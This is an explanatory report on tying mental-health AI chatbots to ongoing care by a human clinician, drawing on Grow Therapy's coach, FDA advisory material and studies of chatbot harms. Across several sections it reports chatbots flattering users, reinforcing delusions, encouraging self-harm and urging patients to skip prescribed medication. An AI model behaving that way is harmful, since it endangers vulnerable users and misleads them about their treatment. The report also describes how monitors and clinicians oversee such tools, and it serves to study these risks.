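# Restricting sensitive AI tools to people under the care of a human professional

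## What does it mean to tie AI access to a human professional?

Some AI tools that talk with people about their mental health are open only to those who already have a therapist. One is coach, a chat program run by Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians. Between sessions, clients can use it to think through a bad day or practise a skill from therapy. According to Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub*, clients can use coach for free as long as they are working with a Grow clinician. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the therapist can read the conversations, receives an alert when the software detects a safety risk, and can switch coach off for one client or for all of them. If an alert has paused a conversation, the therapist decides whether the client gets coach back.

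Coach runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to hold a conversation. It writes each reply from scratch, whereas many older therapy chatbots chose from lines people had written in advance. This makes it far more flexible, but it also means that the user is the first person to read a reply unless someone checks it beforehand, and the reply may be false or too agreeable.

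Many people turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional or medical help, though their makers did not build them for treatment. Coach is a purpose-built tool, and the clinical psychologists who wrote its instructions drew on established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. In this structured talking treatment, patients learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change the habits that keep a problem going.

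Tethered access means offering an AI tool only to people currently under the care of a human professional who knows they use it. Open access means offering the same tool to anyone.

### Four questions about any tether

Two products that require a therapist can still differ greatly in who must approve the user, whether the user's relationship with the therapist must continue, what the therapist sees, and what the therapist can do.

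Therapists don't have to approve a client's use of coach. Eligible clients get it with the app, though their therapist can take it away. Grow Therapy warns clinicians that coach may be wrong for people who are in active psychosis or severe crisis, or who have trouble telling what is real, but whether anyone checks for these problems before a client's first conversation depends on the therapist. A stricter rule would require a decision about each patient. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron describes a similar approach called clinical gatekeeping, in which a professional judges whether a particular tool suits a particular person for a particular task.

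The requirement of a continuing relationship with a professional is hard to define precisely. A patient who sees a therapist every week plainly qualifies, but the answer is less clear for one who last came four months ago and never formally ended treatment. Any real rule needs a cut-off, and a generous one counts patients as being in care even when they have had little recent contact with their therapist.

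The professional can see none of a person's conversations with the AI, only alerts and summaries, or every word. A professional with access to a transcript may not read it. Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for clinicians, states that nobody reads conversations in real time.

A therapist whose client uses coach can turn the tool off, which is much more power than a right to be informed. But the therapist can't turn off other products, and Scult and colleagues concede that a client who loses coach could move to a general-purpose chatbot. They add that clients generally see the advantage of a supervised tool, but this is the impression of a team that includes three Grow employees, and they don't report how many clients switched.

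### From open access to approval of every message

The table sets out five arrangements, from the loosest to the strictest.

| Arrangement | Who approves the user | Must care continue? | What the professional sees | What the professional can do | Tethered access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Nobody | No | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| One-off prescription | A prescriber, once | No | Nothing, unless the patient returns | Refuse to prescribe | Weak case |
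| Ongoing care, conversations hidden | The treating professional, actively or by not objecting | Yes | That the patient uses the tool | Ask about it, withdraw it | Yes |
| Ongoing care with alerts and transcripts | As above | Yes | Flagged risks and the conversations | Withdraw or restore the tool, adjust treatment | Yes |
| Approval of each message | As above | Yes | Every reply before the patient does | Block or rewrite a reply | Yes |

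Ash, a consumer app from the company Slingshot AI, is an example of open access. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that Ash advertises "AI built for therapy" while its terms and conditions say that it is not a healthcare provider. American law helps explain this combination, because it classifies health software largely by its intended use. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is generally a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains that software is not a device if it is for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to any disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists promoting relaxation and managing stress as claims that a wellness product may make. A company that sells a chatbot for stress can therefore stay outside device regulation, while one that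 sells a similar chatbot to treat depression cannot, even if customers type the same things into both.

Thomas Derrick Hull of Slingshot told the FDA's outside advisers in November 2025 that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose and must be paired with professional care, according to the FDA's summary of the meeting. But nobody checks whether users have a therapist, so this is only advice and Ash remains an open-access tool.

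Requiring a prescription is the familiar way to make a patient's access to a product depend on a professional. A digital therapeutic is software that its maker intends as treatment and that regulators oversee as a medical device. A prescription digital therapeutic is one that a patient can get only on a clinician's order. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the briefing paper for the November meeting, reported that fewer than twenty digital mental health devices had been authorised, that none of them used AI, and that they typically needed a prescription. Some are adjuncts, which means they are authorised for use alongside other care, not in its place.

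For the same meeting, the FDA (2025) wrote a hypothetical case that shows how little a prescription can involve. A clinician prescribes a language-model therapist to an adult with major depression who has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software. The patient uses it alone at home, and nothing requires the patient to come back or lets the clinician see the conversations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the clinician in charge of an AI therapy as the person who prescribes it, monitors whether it works and manages adverse events, but a one-off prescription ensures only the first of these.

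The product in the FDA's example is for adults "not currently engaged in therapy", so a rule like Grow's would exclude the very patients the product is meant for. A one-off prescription ties access to a professional only weakly, because the patient doesn't have to go back. A prescription could still tie access to ongoing care if it lapsed every few weeks unless the prescriber saw the patient again.

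Grow's private mode comes close to ongoing care in which the therapist can't see the conversations. A client can tap an icon to hide messages from the therapist, who then sees only those the software flags as a possible safety concern. This may help clients write more freely, but the therapist learns of a problem only if the software catches it or the client mentions it. The arrangement still counts as tethered access because the therapist knows about the tool, keeps seeing the client and can withdraw the tool.

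With private mode off, coach belongs in the row for alerts and transcripts. Sage, an assistant from Jimini Health, probably belongs there too. It gives patients check-ins and action plans between sessions under a clinician's supervision, according to Athletech News' *AI Must Support, Not Replace, Mental Health Professionals, Says White Paper*. Scult and colleagues call coach's form of oversight human-on-the-loop, meaning that software checks every conversation and people review flagged cases and samples. In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person reviews each AI output before or soon after it takes effect. In the strictest form of human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves each message.

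*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement close to this strict end, but short of it. In the study, 100 adults discussed their symptoms with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. All were established patients of one Boston practice, and the study excluded mental health complaints. A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen and could interrupt on set grounds, such as a risk of harm or severe distress, but none had to. However, patients read each reply as it appeared, and the physician corrected errors in a conversation afterwards. The lack of interruptions is encouraging, but with a sample of 100 chats, the true rate of chats needing one could still be up to about 3 in 100.

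In the AMIE study, the "human professional" was also more than one person. A physician watched the chat, and a different clinician then saw the patient. That clinician was not always the patient's regular doctor, so the continuing relationship was with the clinic.

A developer can supervise an AI tool's conversations without limiting access to people under a professional's care. Nicholas Jacobson, the developer of Dartmouth's therapy chatbot Therabot, told the FDA's advisers that the research team reviewed all the messages in its trial. Another speaker, Chase Chick, described an app from his company, Gray Sky AI, in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. Even if a reviewer approved every message, access would not be tethered if the reviewer were a company employee who didn't know the user and anyone could sign up.

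### Supervised laypeople and professional users

Many AI tools in health care are used only by professionals, as part of their own work. Grow also promotes one to its clinicians. *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026) describes a notetaker that captures the themes of a session and drafts a summary, which the therapist can review and share with the client. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that therapists also use language models informally to draft notes or summarise progress, often without the patient's knowledge.

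Both kinds of tool involve a licensed clinician and both can harm a patient, but they differ in who sees a mistake first. If the notetaker's draft includes a symptom the client doesn't have, a therapist who was in the room may be able to strike it out. If the coach produces a foolish reply at midnight, the client reads it immediately, and the therapist may not see it until days later, if at all. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper published in August 2026 raised this concern. Patient-facing functions may need tighter controls, according to the FDA, because people with little expertise are less able to recognise errors.

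Selling a tool only to professionals differs from tethered access because laypeople don't use the tool at all. Evidence that doctors work well with an AI system is little help in predicting how their patients would fare with it alone at home, even if the doctor can read the transcript later.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for tying AI access to a professional depends on three claims: that human support improves results, that a professional's supervision reduces harm, and that the benefits of excluding everyone else outweigh the drawbacks. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

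Human support can be modest. In guided self-help, a person works through a digital treatment alone but has brief, regular contact with a supporter, who need not be a therapist. Blended care combines sessions with a clinician and digital exercises or conversations. A randomised trial is the best way to test whether the human part helps. It assigns people by chance to receive the treatment with or without support, which makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the support.

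For depression, trials often measure that difference with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which patients rate how often nine symptoms have troubled them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and a total of 10 or more usually leads to further assessment for depression. The ninth item covers thoughts of death or self-harm, so the form also serves as a safety check. To compare trials that used different scales, researchers report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average outcomes divided by the spread of scores. If one group ends at 9 points and the other at 12, and the spread is 6, the effect size is 0.5. An effect size of about 0.2 is small, and one of about 0.8 is large.

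An effect size also depends on what the comparison group received. Almost any treatment looks better against a waiting list than against another treatment. The FDA's advisers asked for tougher comparisons, and for trials to measure how people function in daily life as well as the PHQ-9.

It is harder to test whether supervision reduces harm. To test this directly, researchers would give similar people the same tool, with and without a professional watching, and count bad outcomes such as missed suicidal messages, worsening symptoms and dangerous advice. The worst of these are rare, so the trial would have to be very large. Researchers have often not counted harms at all. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a systematic review in which only two trials had explicitly monitored adverse events, though the Academy adds that newer studies have begun to do better. When researchers supervise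 everyone in a trial, as they did in Therabot's, the results can show that the tool works with supervision, but not what the supervision contributed.

In the meantime, the experts rely on judgement. Arthur Kleinman, writing for the American Academy, says a human must always be in the loop. Jacobson agrees for now, but would relax the requirement as evidence of safety builds up. The lawyer Hank Greely puts the burden of proof on those promoting AI, but once they had met that burden, he would not require a human to be involved in its direct use.

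These points leave open whether to exclude people who have no professional. Jacobson considers no generative AI ready to treat patients unsupervised, yet he warned the FDA against a rigid prescription-only approach. Holly Dubois, another contributor to the American Academy's report, wants trained humans involved but points out that more than half of American counties have no psychiatrist. By contrast, Diana Zuckerman of the research group NCHR told the FDA's advisers that devices for major depression should not be available over the counter, partly because patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning label.

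At that meeting, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which reviews the evidence on digital health products, said that digital tools show the greatest benefit for people who are receiving no other care. The restriction would exclude these people. The products she had reviewed were not specifically generative AI therapists, and the psychiatrist John Torous objected that many of the studies had used waiting lists or other inactive comparisons. But a waiting list may be a fair comparison for someone who has no therapist.

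The argument over exclusion depends on substitution, meaning whatever people use in place of a tool they cannot have, including nothing at all. A trial of guided against unguided treatment cannot measure substitution, because everyone in the trial gets the treatment. Evaluating exclusion requires comparing what happens when a person uses the tool unsupervised with what happens when the same person is refused it and may open ChatGPT, wait months for an appointment, or give up.

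## What harm is the restriction meant to prevent?

The main worries about unsupervised use are that chatbots reinforce delusions, mishandle suicidal statements, make people dependent and delay proper care. Almost all the documented harm involves general-purpose chatbots, especially ChatGPT. Purpose-built tools like coach have different instructions and extra safety checks, so they may fail less often or in other ways. Still, the cases show what can happen when someone in trouble talks to a language model for weeks without anyone else knowing.

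### How many users are in crisis

The estimates covering the most people come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence). Mania is a state of extreme energy and poor judgement. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* also gives the company's estimates that 0.15% of weekly users expressed suicidal intent and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

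The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. OpenAI called the figures rough and said that the groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

These are counts of people who seemed to be in crisis while using ChatGPT. They don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they include people who were already suicidal when they opened the app and people the conversation helped.

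### Delusions

Hospital records provide more direct evidence of harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or about 1 in 7,700, whose chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. The reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and had set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three.

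A Danish team found a higher rate using a broader definition of harm. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, 38 of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, about 1 in 1,400, had notes suggesting that a chatbot had worsened their condition. Delusions were the most common problem, but the count also included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

Both studies probably undercount cases, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if someone brought it up and a clinician wrote it down. Neither study can show cause, since a person who is becoming psychotic may well spend more time with a chatbot because of the illness.

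Chat logs at least show who wrote what, and in what order. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user. But everyone in the sample had come forward because something went wrong, so the study can't be used to estimate rates among ordinary users. Most of the chats were also with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

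Newer models encourage delusions less often when given the same conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 harmed users and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. In the original conversations, 86.2% of replies encouraged delusions, for example by endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious. GPT-5.4 did this in 15.6% of replies. Part of that drop arises because the researchers picked excerpts where the original replies were bad. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate was only 50.3%. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a big improvement.

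Scores for other companies' models varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored about 13%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and one version of Grok 4.20 about 70%. Some failures were also more common in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### Suicidal statements

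The 19 harmed users sent 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Those rates are alarming, but they are based on a few people and mostly on an old model.

Current chatbots almost never miss an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Each conversation opened with such a statement, and the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of cases.

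The scripted user then refused that help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five product lines where the team tested two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

After the user changed the subject, the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely did. The results are not a safety ranking, because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, as Nepal and colleagues acknowledge. Their user was also a script with no history, and they tested the models without the extra safeguards that consumer apps may add.

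Hints spread over weeks are harder to catch than a plain statement. In May 2026 OpenAI said that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

Lawsuits describe the worst outcomes. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI at the start of December. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports another suit, in which Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. No court has tested that claim. Complaints can reveal conversations that outsiders would otherwise never see, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to include. The number of suits is also weak evidence of how often such harm occurs.

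### Dependence and delay

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support. All had recent mental health problems, and about half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. About 22% scored at or above the midpoint on a scale of reliance on AI, and 31% did so on a scale of attachment to a particular chatbot.

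More than half (54%) said a chatbot had normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 90.5% said so. Yet 74.8% of the whole sample often found their conversations helpful, and only 3% often found them harmful. Self-reports are weak evidence here because someone whose delusion a chatbot supports may rate the chatbot as very helpful. A single survey also can't show whether reliance on AI makes people worse or whether people who are getting worse rely on it more.

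The evidence on delayed care is the thinnest. Brodeur and colleagues point to research suggesting that chatbots not connected to the health system may treat patients' problems as less urgent than they are, which could lead people to wait. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old with delusions whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages, dating back to three months before they took her to hospital. An adult who had seen those messages might have acted sooner, but one case can't establish that.

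A chatbot's advice to see a professional may do little to shorten a delay in seeing one. Most people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had received such advice, but those who got it more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. Suggestions to turn to a friend or relative, however, were associated with more contact with a trusted person.

### How a professional could prevent these harms

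A professional can prevent harm only if they learn of the problem, understand it in time, and are able to act. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which all three happened, though late. A 19-year-old man with a first psychosis had barely improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. A peer-support worker who had won his trust learned that he spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

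The team switched him to a long-acting injection, with his agreement. They explained how chatbots come to agree with their users, and together they planned to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, and use it only for brief supervised tasks. Over about three months his delusions weakened. This is a single case, and the injection may account for most of the improvement. Still, the team gave him help that a crisis-line number can't, although being under their care hadn't protected him for the first six weeks.

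The table applies the same three conditions to six things a professional might do.

| Safeguard | Main harm | What the professional must learn | How soon | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination before use | Reinforced delusions | Signs of psychosis or mania | Before the first conversation | Refuse access |
| Knowledge of history and medication | Dangerous advice about treatment | That the patient is thinking of changing a dose | Before the dose changes | Reach the patient and offer a safer option |
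| Crisis plan agreed in advance | Mishandled suicidal statements | That the plan's warning signs have appeared | Within hours, sometimes minutes | Contact the patient, a relative or emergency services |
| Notice of deterioration | Delayed care | How the patient has changed over weeks | Before an emergency | Offer an earlier appointment or different treatment |
| Correction of bad advice | Acting on a false or harmful reply | What the chatbot wrote and whether the patient believed it | Before the patient acts on it | Persuade the patient |
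| Limit on duration | Dependence and worse replies in long chats | Total use, including other chatbots | Before heavy use becomes a habit | Enforce a limit the patient can't easily get around |

An examination before use would catch some people, but 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first psychotic episode, and many of them might have looked fine a few months earlier. Someone would have to repeat the examination, because a single check is weak protection against an illness that begins later. And 24 of the 28 had been in outpatient treatment at some point, which suggests that past contact with a clinician offers little protection by itself.

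The crisis plan seems the most promising of the six. It sets out in advance which warning signs matter, whom to call and where to go. One survey participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody would watch her husband, who has Alzheimer's. A therapist who knew that could arrange for someone to watch him. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, only 2% of the chatbot replies urging outside help included a question about what stood in the way of getting it.

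There is also good reason to make the plan early, because someone may accept human help more readily when planning for a crisis than in the middle of one. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank possible replies to a suicidal statement, and scored how strongly they preferred crisis resources or a human to further conversation with the AI. The score was 1.30 among people with no recent suicidal thoughts, but 0.07, or almost no preference, among those with two or more markers of high risk.

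The other safeguards depend heavily on what the professional sees. Scult and colleagues consider it impractical for clinicians to review every message and warn that occasional checks will probably miss important failures. An alert about a suicidal client does little good unless someone who can respond sees it quickly.

### Chatbots the professional doesn't know about

A therapist can switch off a client's AI coach, but the client can still use ChatGPT on the same phone. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. Those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use chatbots this way. The survey found no sign that they were also more likely to tell someone about it, though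 that estimate was very imprecise.

Other surveys have found similar results. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that in a student sample, 35 of 42 chatbot users with current or past treatment had not told their therapist they used one. Half of the 42 were no longer in treatment, so some may have started using chatbots only after it ended. The review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who admit to using a chatbot may not reveal what they discuss with it.

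Many of the people at risk are already under a professional's care. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. That figure is inflated because people could qualify for the study by being treated for a diagnosed condition. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that being in care prevents harmful chatbot conversations. Restricting one tool to people in care would do nothing about their use of other tools unless the professional asked about it. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask routinely, which they could do without restricting anyone's access.

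### Do people say more when nobody is watching?

Supervision could also backfire by making people hold back. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% said they turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional.

A 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of a human presence fairly directly. People talked to a virtual interviewer, which some believed was a computer and others believed was controlled by a person. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and showed their sadness more intensely, according to the summary in *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2025). *Disclosure is not destigmatization* recounts that Lucas's team also found that military service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard assessment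 after deployment. That comparison is a less direct test, because the official assessment may have differed in other ways, including what service members thought would happen to their answers.

Two studies of how much people expect they would disclose found the opposite. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 adults to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things others don't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor typing through a computer, and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the typing doctor and the chatbot could be due to chance, and many people in the typing group thought they had been dealing with a machine. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a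 blend*, people also expected to disclose most to a doctor, less to a doctor using AI, and least to AI alone.

People's behavior in an interview deserves more weight than their predictions of how they would behave. But none of these experiments tested what clients disclose when a therapist they know might read the conversation, which is quite different from having an unseen stranger control a virtual interviewer. Grow's private mode would allow a good test if the company randomly assigned willing clients to use it or not and compared what they wrote. The test would also need to track what happened to the clients, because if no human reads a suicidal message, only the chatbot can respond.

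## How does a supervised AI tool work, and can clinicians keep up with it?

Clients had held 352,649 conversations with coach over about ten months by the time Scult and colleagues described it in September 2026. Their paper and Grow Therapy's help pages give enough detail to trace how a client uses coach from the first login to the end of treatment.

### Getting access

Anyone can install Grow Therapy's app, but the company tells clients that features beyond searching for a session open only once they have booked one. A booking in the company's own system is easy to check, but it is weak proof of care, because a new client could apparently start using coach before meeting the therapist. Grow Therapy also considers coach unsuitable for people with severe personality disorders and unstable attachments, and for those who struggle with boundaries in therapy, which a therapist can hardly judge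 before meeting the client.

Grow Therapy doesn't offer coach to minors, people insured by Kaiser, or residents of Illinois, Maine and Nevada. At least two of those states restrict AI in therapy by law.

Coach is optional, but it is the first screen a client sees after logging in. Grow Therapy's *Use Coach in the iOS mobile app* lists choosing a prompt or typing a message as the step right after login. The therapist can read the message by default.

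The French health insurer Alan makes the choice more explicit. Its members can put medical questions to an on-call doctor by chat, and in 2024 it added an AI system called Mo to the service. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate consent screen for the use of language models on health data. Patients then choose whether to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. Of those who answered, 81% chose Mo, so asking plainly doesn't seem to deter many people.

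### What coach may discuss and what the software checks

Grow's psychologists instructed the model to act as a coach, not a therapist. It can help a client think through an argument or practise a skill. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide a client through traumatic memories or handle a crisis. When one of these comes up, it should direct the client to the therapist and, where needed, to other help. For some topics, such as substance use, the software adds guidance that the psychologists wrote for that topic.

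Grow Therapy names OpenAI and Anthropic among the suppliers of its AI features, so Coach may run on models closely related to those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If so, Coach differs from those products mostly in its instructions and the checks around it.

Before releasing new instructions, Grow tests them on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking more of a drug than the doctor prescribed. A separate language model grades the conversations, and staff compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Grow gives versions that pass to some real clients and keeps others on the old version so that it can compare the two.

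In live use, two models process each client message at the same time. One writes coach's reply, while the other checks the message for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence by a partner and medical emergencies. If the second model finds nothing, the client gets the reply. If it finds a milder concern, coach asks about the client's safety and suggests places to get help. For a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, displays the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and alerts the therapist.

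Scult and colleagues describe this second model as looking for danger in what the client writes, not for mistakes in the AI coach's replies. In their mock conversation, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the AI agrees that the friend is unhealthy to be around and encourages the client to pull away. Nothing the client wrote signals an emergency, so a bad reply like this would be found only afterwards, when another model scores the whole conversation or a person reads it.

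### Suspension, absence and the end of treatment

After a serious alert, the coach stays off until the therapist turns it back on. Grow suggests the therapist follow up with the client and perhaps do a formal suicide risk assessment or update the client's safety plan. But the alert appears in an online portal, and Grow warns clients that their therapist may not see it right away.

Therapists can ask Grow Therapy's clinicians for advice on risky cases through an online form, the *Clinical Risk Consultation Request*. The clinicians usually answer within one or two business days, and a notice on the form announces a closure from December 23 to January 5. Therapists must follow their own emergency procedures for anything urgent. Grow's help pages for coach set no deadline for opening an alert and don't mention anyone who watches the portal when a therapist is ill or on holiday. If a client wrote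 about suicide on the first night of their therapist's two-week holiday, the client would see the crisis number and lose access to coach, and perhaps nobody who knows the client would hear about it until the therapist came back. A colleague covering for the therapist could help only if they received the alerts too.

Many clients stop coming without formally ending treatment. For data storage, Grow considers care over when every provider has discharged the client or 60 days have passed without an appointment. If the same rule governs access to coach, someone who drops out could keep using it for nearly two months while no one expects to see them again. Grow normally deletes the chats 60 days after care ends. This protects privacy, but it may destroy the record before anyone investigates a harm that surfaces later.

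### What Grow learned from its conversations

Ramotar and colleagues report that nearly 80,000 clients used coach in its first five months. According to Grow Therapy's launch announcement (2026), 20% of conversations were about relationships.

Clinicians who reviewed conversations for the company noticed that when clients discussed relationships, coach tended to accept their account of other people without helping them examine their own part in a conflict. Scult and colleagues traced the problem partly to the model's memory. The more of the earlier conversation the model could draw on, the more it adopted the client's view of events. Grow shortened the memory, and scores for sycophancy improved, though the paper doesn't report by how much. But a coach that remembers less may also lose track of a risk that builds up slowly.

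Reviewers also found that the safety model was flagging panic symptoms as emergencies, which stopped conversations and sent people to crisis lines unnecessarily. Grow adjusted the threshold. Scult and colleagues say false alarms fell and the system still caught real dangers, but again they give no figures.

Human review was useful in both repairs, but neither required a client's own therapist. Employees found a pattern across many conversations and changed the product for everyone. A company could do this just as well for an open-access tool.

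Clinicians can't read every conversation, so they start with safety events, low-scoring conversations and unusually long ones, and add a random sample of the rest. They confirmed problems in conversations the software had flagged as poor about four times as often as in unflagged ones. The flags therefore help them decide what to read first, but the ratio doesn't show how many problems the software misses. If the software flagged 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 8% of the flagged ones and 2% of the others were poor, the flagged group would contain 80 poor conversations and the unflagged group 180. More than two-thirds of the poor conversations would then be in the group that clinicians review least.

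The company has also announced that its safety system identified 99% of potential safety concerns in the conversations it reviewed. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations reviewers read and how they chose them. If they read mainly conversations that had already set off an alert, they would find few of the concerns the system missed.

Scult and colleagues report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, as classified by a language model. There was no comparison group, which matters because people often feel somewhat better after writing in a diary or waiting half an hour. The two authors who aren't Grow employees also have ties to the company, one as an adviser and one as a research collaborator. The paper is a useful account of how to run such a system, but it can't show that coach improves treatment or prevents harm.

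### Other ways to supervise

Alan's doctors supervise Mo much more closely. A doctor must rate each message within 15 minutes and write to the patient at the end. The doctor can also hide a message or stop Mo altogether. Over three weeks in 2024, Mo sent 1,265 messages. The doctors rated 45 (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They judged no conversation dangerous overall, though they found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one.

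Although fifteen minutes is fast for a doctor, patients typically answered Mo in about one minute, so someone could read a bad reply and respond to it several times before a doctor rated it. Alan's system also handed anyone who showed signs of mental distress to a human, so the study provides little evidence about supervising an AI that discusses depression or suicide.

Therabot's researchers reviewed every message in their trial. Brodeur and colleagues note that the researchers also contacted participants when a response was inappropriate or when they had an immediate safety concern. An ordinary therapist with a full caseload may not be able to provide the same protection.

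A patient and clinician can also do some of the work in advance. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, propose that people at risk of psychosis write instructions for their AI with a clinician. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, says these could include the themes of the person's past delusions, their early warning signs, and permission for the AI to step in gently if the pattern returns. The patient could also write a calming message to their future self for the AI to display then.

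This approach doesn't require a clinician to be available overnight, and the patient could use the instructions with a general-purpose chatbot that no therapist can turn off. But Morrin and colleagues propose it without reporting any test of it. A patient who is becoming ill could delete the instructions or open a different chatbot, and the model might stop following the instructions in a long conversation.

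### Is there time to read the transcripts?

A therapist with 30 clients who each have four conversations a week with an AI would need 10 hours a week to read the transcripts, at five minutes each. If the therapist sees each client for an hour a week, the reading adds a third to the 30 hours spent with clients, not counting any calls about what the transcripts contain.

Grow's therapists probably have far less to read than this so far. More than half of the 25,000 in its network have at least one client who uses coach. If 12,500 therapists shared the 352,649 conversations equally, each would have about 28 over ten months, or roughly 14 minutes of reading a month. Therapists with several heavy users would have more, and the load may have grown because Grow introduced coach gradually. Still, at this level of use a therapist could read everything. The 10-hour week would arrive only if coach became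 much more popular, as its makers presumably hope it will.

Clinicians may not read an AI's transcripts even when they have time. In the AMIE study, clinicians received a transcript and a summary of each patient's chat with the AI before the appointment. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those (27%) they said they hadn't had a chance to look at either document. That leaves only 44 of the 98 visits for which clinicians confirmed reading something. They may also have read the material for some of the 38 visits without a survey, but busy people tend to skip both the reading and the survey.

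Part of the trouble was that research staff had to send the transcripts by email, and some clinicians disliked getting them outside the time they set aside to prepare. Grow has made access easier by letting its therapists open a client's chats from the day's appointment list or during a video session. Scult and colleagues report how many therapists have a client on coach, but not how often therapists open a transcript. Grow could probably find this in its own records, and it would be a better measure of supervision than the number of conversations.

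### Would a reader notice the problem?

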